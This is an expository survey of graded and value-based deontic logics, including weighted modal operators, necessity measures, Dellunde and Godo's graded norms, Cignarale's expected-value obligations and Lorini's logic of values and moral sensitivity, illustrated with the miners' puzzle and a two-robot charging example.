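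Another way to avoid fixing the number of worlds is to use proportions. *Typology of Axioms for a Weighted Modal Logic* (Legastelois, Lesot and Revault d'Allonnes, 2017) gives the box a weight α between 0 and 1. The weighted formula is true when at least a share α of the accessible worlds satisfy φ, or when no worlds are accessible. A box with weight 1 is the ordinary box. A formula that holds with weight 0.9 also holds with every lower weight, so the highest weight at which it holds is the most informative.

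### Degrees of necessity

The second kind of grade is easiest to see in possibility theory, an alternative to probability theory. A necessity measure N assigns each proposition a number from 0 to 1. A contradiction gets 0 and a tautology gets 1, a proposition never gets more than one it entails, and a conjunction takes the lower of its parts' degrees:

N(φ ∧ ψ) = min(N(φ), N(ψ))

Legastelois and colleagues describe a model from which this rule follows. Each world has a degree of exceptionality, and the strength of φ is the exceptionality of the least exceptional world where φ fails. The conjunction φ ∧ ψ fails at every world where φ or ψ fails, so its strength is the lower of the strengths of φ and ψ. For norms, we can read "exceptional" as "bad", so a norm is strong when even the mildest way of violating it is very bad.

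There is no matching rule for disjunctions. "It rains or it does not rain" has degree 1, but both parts have degree 0 when the agent has no view either way. The parts cannot both have a positive degree, because their conjunction would then have one too, and a contradiction has degree 0.

Links between worlds can also have weights, which may represent the probability of a transition or the strength of a connection. *Weighted Modal Logic in Epistemic and Deontic Contexts* (Dong, Wáng and Li, 2021) puts explicit weights in both the models and the formulas. *A Modal Logic for Possibilistic Reasoning with Fuzzy Formal Contexts* (Howlader and Liau, 2025) combines a weighted necessity operator, which concerns whether all accessible worlds satisfy φ, with a weighted "sufficiency" operator, which concerns whether all φ-worlds are accessible.

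### The same three norms, counted and measured

Suppose a warehouse robot has three norms: keep the exit clear, stay under the speed limit and report any damage. It has ten accessible worlds, and it violates each norm in exactly one of them.

| Worlds | Exit clear? | Under the limit? | Damage reported? | Exceptionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ to w₇ | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| w₈ | No | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
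| w₉ | Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 |
| w₁₀ | Yes | Yes | No | 0.9 |

When we count worlds, each norm holds in nine of the ten, so □₁ is true of each norm. The robot satisfies all three norms in only seven worlds. If all the violations had fallen in the same world, the conjunction would have held in nine, but from the three separate counts we can conclude only □₃ of the conjunction, which guarantees that it holds in at least seven. With ten such norms, the counts would not guarantee any world in which the robot satisfies them all, since it could violate a different norm in each world.

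Each norm has necessity degree 0.9, because the only world that violates it has exceptionality 0.9. The least exceptional world that violates any of the norms also has exceptionality 0.9, so their conjunction also has degree 0.9. Adding more norms of the same degree would not lower it.

The two kinds of number are independent. If we reduce the exceptionality of w₁₀ to 0.4, the strength of the norm about damage drops to 0.4 and the strength of the conjunction drops too, but every count stays the same.

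Counting is therefore the right tool when failures accumulate. Each added norm makes the robot less likely to comply with everything. Probability behaves in the same way. If the robot keeps each of three norms with probability 0.9, it keeps all three with probability at least 0.7, and 0.729 if the violations are independent. Necessity degrees suit questions of priority, since a rule book of three very important rules is not less important than each of them. It is a mistake to assign 0.9 as a priority and then draw conclusions from it as if it were a frequency.

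### Grades attached to whole norms

In *Introducing Grades in Deontic Logics* (2008), Dellunde and Godo added grades to standard deontic logic. The grade applies to the whole norm, and O φ is still either true or false at each world. The grade represents the norm's importance in one of their two logics and a probability in the other.

A model consists of a model of standard deontic logic plus a measure on its sets of worlds. The degree of N(O φ) is the necessity measure of the set of worlds where O φ is true. P(O φ) works the same way with a probability measure. The formula 0.8 → N(O φ) means that the norm O φ has an importance of at least 0.8. The arrow comes from fuzzy logic, where an implication is fully true exactly when its second part is at least as true as its first. So N(O φ) → N(O ψ) means that O ψ is at least as important as O φ.

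The two logics need to be built on different fuzzy logics. For importance, Dellunde and Godo use Gödel logic, in which the value of a conjunction is the minimum of the values of its parts. For probability, they use Łukasiewicz logic, in which the conjunction of x and y has the value x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative. Applied to three values of 0.9, this gives 0.7, the same result as counting.

The logic of importance is complete, meaning that whatever follows from a set of graded norms, even an infinite set, can be proved from it. Dellunde and Godo prove this by treating each graded norm as an atomic sentence of Gödel logic and adding the rules for necessity measures as premises. Any assignment of degrees that satisfies the premises yields a measure on the canonical model of standard deontic logic, so the completeness of Gödel logic carries over. For probability they prove only "Pavelka-style"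 completeness, which means that the lowest degree a formula has in any model of a theory equals the least upper bound of the degrees one can prove for it. A formula can therefore be fully true in every model of an infinite theory even though one can prove only that its degree is at least 0.9, at least 0.99 and so on.

Dellunde and Godo illustrate importance with a company that has two rules. Premium customers must get a discount, and customers who place special orders must not. John is a premium customer who has placed a special order. In standard deontic logic, applying both rules to him produces a contradiction. Dellunde and Godo give the second rule a higher degree, work out the degree to which the theory supports a contradiction, and accept only conclusions with a higher degree than that. The contradiction gets the degree of the weaker rule, so they accept only the stronger rule's conclusion,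 that John must not get a discount.

The answer is sensible, but the logic as defined does not produce it. N can apply only to formulas whose atomic sentences are all within the scope of O, which excludes "if John is a premium customer, then he ought to get a discount". More seriously, the theory about John implies that a contradiction has a positive degree, but one of the axioms gives every contradiction degree 0. The theory therefore has no models, and everything follows from it to degree 1. The method works without that axiom.

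The axiom also fits badly with one of the motives for the project. Dellunde and Godo cite the moral philosopher W. D. Ross, who, in discussing conflicts between obligations, held that obligations come in degrees. But O φ and O¬φ contradict each other in standard deontic logic, so a necessity measure can't give a positive degree to both a strong duty to keep a promise and a weaker duty to break it.

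In the example for probability, a disabled shopper compares the probability of "it is obligatory to have an accessible entrance and to keep the reserved parking places free" for two supermarkets and picks the one with the higher probability. Dellunde and Godo call this the probability of compliance, but by their truth condition it is the probability that the obligation exists. The same disability law applies to both supermarkets, so both probabilities should be 1, even if one supermarket doesn't comply. *Probabilistic Deontic Logics* (de Wit et al., 2023) makes better use of such formulas, with the probability expressing uncertainty about whether a norm holds, as when somebody has not yet learned the local rules.

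Both graded logics are conservative extensions of standard deontic logic, so they prove exactly the same ungraded formulas as it does. They therefore inherit its paradoxes, as Dellunde and Godo acknowledge. In the graded version of Alf Ross's paradox, the norm "mail the letter or burn it" must be at least as important as "mail the letter". Tautologies such as "it rains or does not rain" are obligatory and have the highest possible importance. Dellunde and Godo present standard deontic logic as a test case and plan to apply the method to other systems, including logics of conditional obligation.

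### Obligation from expected value

Grades on norms leave open how an agent should choose when it does not know the outcome of its actions. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, puts the numbers on worlds instead. Each world has a desirability, which is a natural number, and an agent's "deontic expectation" is the average desirability of the worlds it considers possible:

E = (sum of the desirabilities of the accessible worlds) / (number of accessible worlds)

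The linguist Daniel Lassiter argues that "ought" depends on expected moral value as rational choice depends on expected utility. Cignarale combines this idea with action model logic, a logic of how events change what agents know. For each available action, the agent imagines the worlds compatible with performing it and averages their desirability. The agent ought to perform action α under condition φ when φ is true after α and no alternative has a higher average.

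The standard test is the miners' puzzle. Ten miners are trapped together, either all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and water is coming. Rescuers can block one shaft, which sends all the water into the other and kills anybody there. If they block neither, the water divides and one miner dies. The desirability of a world is the number of miners saved:

| Action | Miners in A | Miners in B | Average |
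|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

So the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. If they learn that the miners are in A, only the first column remains and the averages become 10, 0 and 9, so they ought to block A.

Using the ranking of worlds from the previous section leads to a worse choice. In the best worlds, all ten miners survive and the rescuers have blocked a shaft. "Block A or block B" is therefore obligatory and blocking neither is forbidden, even though the rescuers don't know which shaft to block.

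Cignarale's second case shows how one agent's knowledge can create a duty to tell another. Alice has to choose between two drugs for a patient. Drug d almost always works but does nothing for people with a certain allergy, while drug d′ works in 40 per cent of cases either way. Alice doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy. For her, d has an average value of 50, from 100 without the allergy and 0 with it, and d′ has a value of 40, so she ought to give d. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic, which makes the value of d 0. If Alice knew this too, she ought to give d′, so Bethany ought to inform her.

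When several actions tie for the highest average, each is obligatory. If the rescuers' only options were to block A or to block B, they would have an obligation to do each, although they could do only one. Yan and He's logic of instrumental obligation has the same oddity when two means are equally good. Cignarale regards such conflicts as an expected feature of deontic logics and does not try to resolve them.

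The logic's reduction axioms translate every statement about obligation into one without O, and Cignarale uses them to prove soundness and completeness. The axiom for negation contains an error. It equates "the agent ought to do α under condition ¬φ" with "α is possible, and it is not the case that the agent ought to do α under condition φ". If φ is a contradiction, nobody ever ought to do anything under condition φ, so the axiom makes every possible action obligatory, including blocking shaft A. The right-hand side should also require that α has the highest average, as the truth condition for O does.

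### Where the numbers come from

Dellunde and Godo call necessity measures purely qualitative because only the order of the degrees matters, so whoever supplies the degrees needs only a ranking. The company in their example needs to know that the rule about special orders comes first, and degrees of 0.2 and 0.3 would express this as well as 0.1 and 0.9. Many organisations already have such an order, with laws overriding regulations and regulations overriding house rules.

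Comparing averages requires more than the order of the outcomes. Suppose that blocking neither shaft would save only four miners instead of nine. Saving ten is still best, blocking neither is still second and saving nobody is still worst. But the average for blocking neither is now 4, below the 5 for blocking a shaft, so the obligation changes. A rule that uses only the order can't give both answers, so the numbers must also represent how much better one outcome is than another. Multiplying them all by the same positive number or adding the same amount to each doesn't affect which average is highest, but other changes may.

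Some rules for choosing under uncertainty are purely ordinal, such as picking the action with the best worst case. Under this rule, an agent should block neither shaft, whether that saves nine miners, four or only one. But few people would give up an even chance of saving all ten to be certain of saving one.

Ordinal grades for norms have a related weakness. If we know only how important each norm is, the minimum rule makes a world's badness equal to the degree of the most important norm it violates. Breaking one norm of degree 0.6 is then worse than breaking ten of degree 0.5, and breaking those ten is no worse than breaking just one of them. This may be right when comparing a ban on killing with parking rules, but it is less plausible for norms of nearly equal importance.

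The robot needs only an order when one norm clearly has priority or when the outcome of each action is certain. It needs cardinal numbers when it must weigh a small sure loss against the risk of a large one, and these numbers always contain moral assumptions. In the miners' puzzle, the desirability of a world is the number of people alive, which assumes that every life counts equally and that the tenth life saved adds as much as the first. In the hospital example, desirability is the drug's success rate, which ignores side effects.

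Cignarale treats every world that the agent considers possible as equally likely, so the averages also depend on how finely the model divides the worlds. Suppose that blocking neither shaft would save six miners. If the model has one world for each shaft, blocking neither is best, because blocking either one saves an average of five. If the model instead has separate worlds for the upper and lower levels of shaft A, blocking A saves ten miners in two of the three worlds, an average of about 6.7. Blocking A then becomes obligatory, although nobody has learned anything about where the miners are. Explicit probabilities would solve this problem, and Cignarale lists them as future work.

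Cignarale also assumes that all agents agree on how desirable each world is. This is harmless in the mine example, where everybody wants the miners out. It would not work for agents with different moral values, or for a single agent whose desires conflict with its values, since each motive needs its own degree. A designer who distrusts these degrees can instead count how many of an agent's values each world satisfies, but this gives a minor value the same weight as a major one.

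## How an agent's values produce its preferences and obligations

Most of the systems described so far start from a ranking of worlds or a number for each world. Lorini's logic of evaluation computes the ranking from the agent's values and knowledge, and it uses no numbers. For each agent i, the language adds three operators and a special atomic formula to propositional logic:

- Kᵢ φ means that i knows that φ.
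- Vᵢ φ means that i has the value that φ, or in other words considers φ a good state of affairs.
- [⪯ᵢ] φ means that φ is true at every world that is at least as good for i as the current one.
- idᵢ means that the current world is ideal for i.

K̂ᵢ φ abbreviates ¬Kᵢ¬φ, so it means that i considers φ possible. Similarly, ⟨⪯ᵢ⟩φ means that φ is true at some world at least as good as the current one.

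### From values to a ranking

In an evaluative model, each agent has an equivalence relation ≡ᵢ that links the worlds it cannot tell apart. The worlds that i cannot tell apart from w form its information set at w. Each agent also has a preference relation ⪯ᵢ and a neighbourhood function N, where N(i, w) is the collection of i's values at w. Each value is a set of worlds, and Vᵢ φ is true at w when the φ-worlds in i's information set form a member of N(i, w). Let Sat(i, w) be the collection of i's values that w satisfies, which are the members of N(i, w) that contain w. The model must meet five constraints:

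- **C1.** An agent compares only worlds in the same information set.
- **C2.** Every value is a set of worlds within the information set.
- **C3.** An agent has the same values at every world in its information set, so it knows what its values are.
- **C4.** w ⪯ᵢ v if and only if Sat(i, w) ⊆ Sat(i, v).
- **C5.** idᵢ is true at w if and only if Sat(i, w) = N(i, w).

Under C4, the central rule, world v is at least as good as world w exactly when v satisfies every value that w satisfies. The rule has to apply only within an information set, although the printed version omits this restriction. Otherwise a world that satisfies no values would rank below every world in the model, including those that C1 forbids the agent to compare with it.

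Suppose a doctor in intensive care values saving one patient and also values saving another. There are four possible worlds, in which she saves both patients, only the first, only the second, or neither. The world where she saves both is ideal, and the world where she saves neither is the worst. The other two are incomparable, because each satisfies a value that the other doesn't.

The constraints do not require N to contain anything that follows from the agent's values. Each of Lorini's three examples therefore has a model:

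| Formula | Example |
|---|---|
| Vᵢφ ∧ Vᵢψ ∧ ¬Vᵢ(φ ∧ ψ) | The host values inviting Ann and values inviting Bob, but does not value inviting both |
| Vᵢφ ∧ Vᵢψ ∧ ¬Vᵢ(φ ∨ ψ) | The doctor values saving each patient, but does not value saving one or the other |
| Vᵢ(φ ∧ ψ) ∧ ¬Vᵢφ | Mary values a return to school with precautions, but does not value a return regardless of precautions |

Only the third freedom affects the ranking. If a world satisfies φ ∧ ψ, it satisfies both φ and ψ, so any world at least as good also satisfies φ ∧ ψ. Adding the conjunction to the list therefore changes no comparison, and a similar argument covers the disjunction of two values. This causes a problem for the party example, because the world where the host invites both Ann and Bob satisfies both of her values and is therefore ideal by C5, however embarrassing the evening is. To rank it lower, she needs another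 value, such as keeping the two apart, and then her values conflict.

Different agents can have different values. Ann and Bob may agree that unfair acts are deplorable, but Ann, a utilitarian, thinks acting fairly means aiming for the greatest total utility, while Bob, who follows John Rawls, thinks it means aiming to help the worst-off person. Lorini attributes this difference to what each of them knows, but it looks more like an ethical disagreement than a lack of information.

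*A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (Lorini, 2021) presents a companion logic that takes a ranking of worlds by desirability as a basic part of the model and requires that any two worlds in an information set be comparable. The logic of evaluation derives its ranking from the agent's values, but that ranking is usually incomplete.

### Conflicting values and impossible values

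Lorini defines two optional conditions on values. Value realism requires every value to hold in at least one world that the agent considers possible. Value consistency requires at least one of those worlds to be ideal, meaning that all the agent's values hold in it. Consistency implies realism, but not the other way round. Suppose the doctor has only one ventilator and knows that she can't save both patients. Each of her values is achievable, so they are realistic, but they are not consistent.

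*Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (2024) uses "consistent" more loosely. It requires only that no value be equivalent to the negation of another, and the doctor's values meet this requirement.

Lorini illustrates unrealistic values with a pacifist who knows that human conflict is unavoidable. One version of the logic allows such values, and another assumes that rational agents discard them at once. Oddly, in the version that allows them, a pacifist who values universal peace, and knows that both it and a war of everybody against everybody are impossible, also values the war. This follows because an agent that values one formula values every formula true at the same possible worlds, and impossible states of affairs are all true at none.

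Lorini suggests that agents can hold unrealistic values and filter them out before they affect any decision. This is right about the ranking, since no world satisfies an impossible value and such a value therefore cannot affect how worlds compare. But by C5, an agent with even one impossible value has no ideal worlds, so the suggestion is wrong about those.

### Rational choice and the two robots

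A world is one of the agent's best alternatives if no world in its information set is strictly better. Lorini sorts the best alternatives into "candidate choices", putting two worlds in the same group when the agent is indifferent between them. The doctor with one ventilator has two candidate choices, to save the first patient or to save the second. He then defines an operator for choice:

Cᵢ φ = K̂ᵢ(φ ∧ [⪯ᵢ]φ)

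The formula means that φ is true at some possible world and at every world at least as good as that one. Lorini reads it as "agent i can rationally choose that φ" and states that it is true exactly when φ holds throughout some candidate choice.

This equivalence requires best worlds to exist, as they always do in finite models. An infinite model in *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* (van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit, 2013) is a counterexample. The paper studies evidence rather than values but ranks worlds by the same kind of rule. If the evidence is read as values, the model could represent an agent that values saving at least one life, at least two lives and so on without end, and that considers every number possible. There is always a better world, so the agent has no candidate choices, yet Cᵢ is true of "at least ten lives".

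If an agent's values are consistent, its ideal worlds are better than all others and form its only candidate choice. Lorini uses this fact in the example of the two robots and the blocked charger. Let rᵢ mean that robot i clears the path and cᵢ that it charges its battery. Let e₂ mean that robot 1 exploits robot 2, and e₁ that robot 2 exploits robot 1. There are four hypotheses:

1. Robot 1 has the values c₁ and ¬e₂, and robot 2 has the values c₂ and ¬e₁.
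2. Each robot knows that any world where it charges without exploiting the other is ideal for it.
3. Each robot knows that nobody charges unless the path is clear, and that the path is clear only if at least one of them clears it.
4. Each robot knows that if only one of them clears the path, the other is exploiting it.

The formula for the first hypothesis mistakenly assigns the value ¬e₁ to robot 1, and the result for robot 2 would not follow from the formula as printed.

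Suppose both robots' values are consistent. Robot 1 then considers at least one ideal world possible. In any such world it charges its battery, so somebody has cleared the path. If robot 2 had cleared it alone, robot 1 would be exploiting robot 2, which cannot happen in a world that is ideal for robot 1. So robot 1 clears the path in all its ideal worlds. It can rationally choose to clear the path, and it cannot rationally choose not to. The same argument applies to robot 2.

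The argument doesn't use the second hypothesis, but that hypothesis could replace the assumption of consistency if each robot considers it possible to charge without exploiting the other.

Five worlds show how the ranking works:

| World | Who clears the path? | Who charges? | Values satisfied for robot 1 | Values satisfied for robot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| w₂ | Robot 1 | Both | Both | Charged battery |
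| w₃ | Robot 2 | Both | Charged battery | Both |
| w₄ | Neither | Neither | No exploitation | No exploitation |
| w₅ | Robot 2 | Robot 2 | Neither | Both |

Robot 1's ideal worlds are w₁ and w₂, and robot 2's are w₁, w₃ and w₅. If each robot clears the path, they reach w₁, which is ideal for both, without negotiating. Lorini also shows that if each robot knows all four hypotheses, each knows what the other can rationally choose. This knowledge gives neither robot a reason to leave the work to the other. Even if robot 1 were certain that robot 2 would clear the path, so that only w₁, w₃ and w₅ remained possible, its best world would still be w₁.

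A candidate choice is a state of affairs that the agent could rationally aim for, even if the agent does not control it. If robot 1 also valued not being exploited, its only ideal world would be w₁, and it could "rationally choose" that robot 2 clears the path, which is not up to robot 1. Lorini leaves a comparison with logics of agency for later work.

### Axioms and completeness

Knowledge obeys the axioms of S5 and preference those of S4. Seven further axioms connect the operators:

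| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| Kᵢφ → [⪯ᵢ]φ | What the agent knows holds at every world at least as good as this one |
| Kᵢ(φ ↔ ψ) → (Vᵢφ → Vᵢψ) | An agent that values φ also values anything it knows to be equivalent |
| Vᵢφ → KᵢVᵢφ | The agent knows its values |
| (Vᵢφ ∧ φ) → [⪯ᵢ]φ | Any world at least as good as this one satisfies every value that this one satisfies |
| (Vᵢφ ∧ idᵢ) → φ | An ideal world satisfies every value |
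| [⪯ᵢ]φ → Kᵢ(idᵢ → φ) | What holds at every world at least as good as this one holds at every ideal world |
| idᵢ → [⪯ᵢ]idᵢ | Any world at least as good as an ideal world is ideal |

Two optional axioms express the conditions on values. Realism is Kᵢφ → ¬Vᵢ¬φ, and consistency is K̂ᵢ idᵢ.

The fourth axiom in the table captures only half of C4. It requires a better world to preserve the values already satisfied, but no axiom requires a world that preserves them to be at least as good. Lorini's completeness proof therefore uses "quasi-models", in which only the first half of C4 has to hold. In a quasi-model, an ideal world must also satisfy every value, but a world can satisfy every value without being ideal. Ideal worlds are still at least as good as every other world in the information set.

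The usual construction from maximal consistent sets gives completeness for quasi-models. Lorini then turns any quasi-model into an evaluative model that satisfies the same formulas:

1. Make two copies of every world.
2. Keep the old ranking within each set of copies, and put both copies of each ideal world at the top.
3. For each copy of a world that is not ideal, add a new value, which consists of that copy and all the worlds at least as good as it.

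If u is not at least as good as a non-ideal world v, then v satisfies the new value made for it and u does not. This gives the missing half of C4. The new values make no new formula Vᵢφ true, because each contains one copy of a world without the other, and the two copies satisfy the same formulas. Van Benthem and colleagues prove a similar result for evidence, although the models they construct are often much larger than the originals.

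Lorini's theorem implies that a prover cannot recover the whole ranking from a description of the agent's values. In the table of worlds, w₃ is better than w₅ for robot 1, because robot 1 at least charges its battery in w₃. This comparison does not follow from the four hypotheses, or from any longer list of formulas about the robot's knowledge, values and ideal worlds, because robot 1 might have another value that no formula expresses and that favours w₅. A designer must either add the comparison as a premise or give the program a complete model from which to compute the ranking.

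Lorini did not settle whether satisfiability is decidable. He expected to prove it decidable by filtration, a standard method for shrinking a model to a finite size. The smaller model can still be exponentially larger than the formula, so this would only show that the problem is in NEXPTIME, the class of problems a nondeterministic machine can solve in exponential time. His argument that the problem is EXPTIME-hard uses a 1996 result by Edith Hemaspaandra about adding an operator for "at every world" to logics of this kind. Knowledge acts as this operator here, because an agent ranks only worlds in its information set. His 2021 conjecture that the problem is EXPTIME-complete appears to still be open.

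### From values to obligations

Lorini's paper has no operator for obligation, but its language can define one. The results about obligation below follow from his axioms and semantics, although he does not state them. Let

Oᵢ φ = Kᵢ(idᵢ → φ)

By this definition, φ ought to be the case according to i's values when φ is true at every ideal world that i considers possible. The definition has the same form as Stig Kanger's older one, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* traces back to Leibniz. Kanger defined "p is obligatory" as □(d → p), where d means that all normative demands are met. *Deontic Logic* objects that this may be circular, since a normative demand already seems to be an obligation. C5 avoids the circle by defining ideal worlds in terms of values, provided we can say what an agent values without using "ought".

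Every value yields an obligation:

1. If i has the value that φ, then i knows that it has this value, by the axiom Vᵢφ → KᵢVᵢφ.
2. By the axiom (Vᵢφ ∧ idᵢ) → φ, it is a theorem that Vᵢφ → (idᵢ → φ), and i knows every theorem.
3. So i knows that idᵢ → φ, which is what Oᵢφ means.

This definition may produce too many obligations. It implies that somebody who values giving half her income to charity ought to do so, though most people would consider that generous rather than required. Likewise, it implies that somebody who values revenge ought to take it. Oᵢ therefore expresses what an agent ought to do given its own values, whether or not those values are good.

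Not every obligation is a value, because Oᵢ is closed under logical consequence, as knowledge is, and Vᵢ is not. If Mary values a return to school with precautions, then there ought to be a return to school, because there is one in each of her ideal worlds. It doesn't follow that there ought to be a return without precautions, but the closure of Oᵢ does bring back Ross's paradox, in which an agent that values mailing a letter ought to mail it or burn it.

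Closure has an advantage in the case of a surgeon who knows that her patient will survive only if she amputates a leg. It seems right that she ought to amputate, but wrong that she must value the amputation. Knowing that survival requires amputation is enough for the obligation, but she comes to value the amputation only if she also knows that it will save the patient, which makes amputation and survival equivalent.

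Axiom D holds for Oᵢ exactly when the agent's values are consistent. If they conflict, there are no ideal worlds and everything is obligatory, just as when obligations conflict in standard deontic logic without D. Under consistency, Oᵢ and Cᵢ are the same operator, since the ideal worlds are then the only candidate choice. They differ when values conflict, as for the doctor with one ventilator:

| State of affairs | Obligatory (Oᵢ)? | Rational to choose (Cᵢ)? | In every candidate choice? |
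|---|---|---|---|
| She saves the first patient | Yes | Yes | No |
| She saves the second patient | Yes | Yes | No |
| She saves both patients | Yes | No | No |
| She saves one or the other | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She saves neither patient | Yes | No | No |

Oᵢ gives her no guidance. Cᵢ rules out letting both patients die, and it allows her to save either one without implying that she can save both.

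The last column is closest to the ordinary judgment that the doctor ought to save one of the two. In a finite model, the language can express it as Kᵢ⟨⪯ᵢ⟩[⪯ᵢ]φ. Van Benthem and colleagues use a formula of the same form for belief, to mean that φ is true in all the most plausible worlds. As an operator for obligation, it always satisfies axiom D, even when values conflict, and always allows two obligations to combine into one. But a value no longer guarantees an obligation. The doctor values saving the first patient but has no obligation to save that patient in particular.

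The second operator also handles duties the agent has already violated better than Oᵢ does. Suppose robot 1 knows that it has let robot 2 do all the clearing, so that only w₃ and w₅ remain possible. The value "no exploitation" can no longer be satisfied, so there are no ideal worlds and Oᵢ makes everything obligatory. But w₃ is still better than w₅, so under the second operator robot 1 ought at least to charge its battery. Oddly, this operator also implies that robot 1 ought to have exploited robot 2, because any known fact is true in all the best worlds. The ranking semantics similarly implied earlier that, given a dog, there ought to be a dog.

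### Adding a value

Lorini extends the logic with an operation called value expansion. The formula [+ⱼψ]φ means that φ is true after every agent in a group J has added ψ to its values. The expansion is public, so all agents have common knowledge of it. It has three effects on each member of the group:

- The set of ψ-worlds in the agent's information set becomes one of its values.
- The agent loses any preference for a ¬ψ-world over a ψ-world, including the weak preference that is part of being indifferent between them.
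- Only those ideal worlds where ψ is true remain ideal.

The second effect follows from C4. If w satisfies the new value and v does not, then v can no longer be at least as good as w. Lorini states this correctly in his formula but reverses it in his explanation.

A "suggestion" changes preferences in the same way in *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade* (van Benthem and Liu 2007). In the paper's example, someone is indifferent between taking a trip and staying at home until a friend says "Let's take a trip!" The suggestion removes the link that made staying at home at least as good as the trip, so the person now prefers the trip. If the person had been unable to compare the two options, the suggestion would have had no effect. If an indifferent person hears a suggestion to take the trip and then a suggestion to stay at home, they end up unable to compare the two.

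Suppose robot 1 adds the value of not being exploited, ¬e₁. The only world in the table that violates it is w₂, where robot 1 does all the clearing. Robot 1 was indifferent between w₁ and w₂ but now prefers w₁. It preferred w₂ to w₃, w₄ and w₅ but can no longer compare w₂ with any of them, even w₅, where it exploits its colleague and ends up with a flat battery. Although w₂ satisfies two values that w₅ violates, w₅ satisfies the new value and w₂ does not, so neither world is better.

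As in the logic of commands, reduction axioms translate every statement about a value expansion into a statement about the original model, which gives a complete axiom system. By the axiom for ideal worlds, for example, a world is ideal after the expansion exactly when it was ideal before and ψ is true there. It follows that if φ is a plain factual statement, then Oᵢφ holds after i adds the value ψ exactly when Oᵢ(ψ → φ) held before. So an expansion never cancels such an obligation, and it makes everything obligatory if ψ was already forbidden.

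Lorini notes that an agent can keep its values consistent by accepting a new value only if it holds in at least one of the agent's ideal worlds. He leaves two further operations for later work. Value forgetting would remove a value, and value revision would add one and then restore consistency.

### Inclusion or counting

Lorini also mentions a quantitative alternative to C4, in which v is at least as good as w when it satisfies at least as many values. Any two worlds are then comparable. With robot 1's three values, the two rules can be compared directly:

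| World | Charges? | Avoids exploiting robot 2? | Avoids being exploited? | Number of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| w₂ | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| w₃ | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| w₄ | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| w₅ | No | No | Yes | 1 |

Both rules put w₁ at the top. Under inclusion, w₂, w₃ and w₄ are incomparable with each other, and w₅ is worse than w₃ and w₄ but incomparable with w₂. Under counting, w₂, w₃ and w₄ are equally good and all better than w₅.

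Incomparability and indifference lead to different results when one option improves slightly. If w₂ also satisfied a fourth value that w₃ and w₄ lack, it would rank above both under counting but remain incomparable with them under inclusion.

Counting ranks w₂ and w₅ more sensibly than inclusion does, but in Lorini's semantics the ranking can change when the robot learns nothing new about what happens in either world. Suppose robot 1 learns that only one robot will clear the path and that it will charge only if it clears the path itself. Only w₂ and w₅ remain possible. "Robot 1 charges" and "robot 1 does not exploit robot 2" are now both true only at w₂, so they are the same set of worlds and count as one value. The score changes from two against one to one against one, and robot 1 becomes indifferent between the two worlds. Inclusion does not have this problem, because merging two values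 that hold at the same worlds never changes how it compares worlds.

Counting the formulas on a written list would avoid the merger, but the result would then depend on how the list was worded. A designer who wrote both "the battery is charged" and "the battery is not flat" would give that value double weight. Counting also requires a finite list, while Lorini requires only a countable one. On an infinite list, a world that satisfies every second value would tie with a world that satisfies all of them.

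Neither rule can treat one value as more important than another. If a doctor valued both saving a patient and keeping a lunch appointment but could do only one, the two options would be incomparable under inclusion and equally good under counting. Lorini planned a version with weights or priorities, and *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) compares plans by values in order of priority.

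## Desires, moral values and moral sensitivity

An earlier theory of Lorini's includes the desires and weights that his logic of evaluation lacks, but it needs numbers to do so. He presents its main theorems in *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents* (Lorini, 2017), a lecture that draws on two of his papers. Every situation has a degree of pleasantness, which reflects the agent's desires, and a degree of ideality, which reflects the agent's moral values. A third number, moral sensitivity, determines how much each contributes to the agent's utility.

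### Where desires and values come from

Lorini (2017) follows Hume's account of desire. To desire something is to picture it with pleasure, and this pleasure moves the agent to bring it about. Moral values have no necessary link with pleasure, and an agent may feel nothing physically when it fulfills or violates one.

Desires and moral values also have different origins. Bodily needs and other conditions activate desires, as thirst activates a desire for water. Some values, such as fairness, may be innate products of evolution. Others are group norms that members have made their own. For example, a citizen who identifies with her country pays her taxes partly because she feels obliged to, not only because she fears punishment.

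Desires and moral values are harder to distinguish in machines. Lorini's example of an artificial desire is a care robot's desire to give an old person some medicine, which becomes active every day at 4 pm. This aim has nothing to do with the robot's own needs and could just as well be a moral value, so in a robot "desire" and "value" are labels that the designer assigns.

Some philosophers question the distinction between desires and moral values for people too. *Desires, Values and Norms* argues that whatever a person desires appears to them as something that ought to be, or that they ought to do. If so, even a craving contains an "ought". *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, rejects the definition of utility as pleasure or welfare. A person who wants to reduce animal suffering, and knows that eating less meat would do so, has good reason to eat less meat.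 A single utility function can represent this aim alongside the person's appetites without sorting them into moral and non-moral. Lorini needs to sort them because he wants to express how moral an agent is.

### Moral sensitivity from 0 to 10

Lorini's slides state theorems about utility without a formula for it, but the inequalities in them fit a weighted sum. If m is the agent's moral sensitivity and max is the top of the scale, then

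utility(w) = (max − m) × pleasantness(w) + m × ideality(w)

A purely hedonistic agent has a moral sensitivity of 0, and a purely moral agent has the maximum. By Lorini's first comparison theorem, ψ has less utility than φ for a purely hedonistic agent if ψ is less pleasant for that agent, and for a purely moral agent if ψ is less ideal for that agent. Lorini regards a person's sensitivity as a personality trait, acquired from culture or fixed by genes.

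Suppose Eve can eat the forbidden fruit, eat a permitted fruit or go hungry, and all degrees run from 0 to 10:

| Option | Pleasantness | Ideality | Utility at m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden fruit | 9 | 0 | 90 | 72 | 54 | 45 | 0 |
| Permitted fruit | 3 | 10 | 30 | 44 | 58 | 65 | 100 |
| Hunger | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 100 |

Eve takes the forbidden fruit if her moral sensitivity is below 3.75 and the permitted fruit if it is higher. But at 10 she is indifferent between eating the permitted fruit and eating nothing, because the two are equally ideal.

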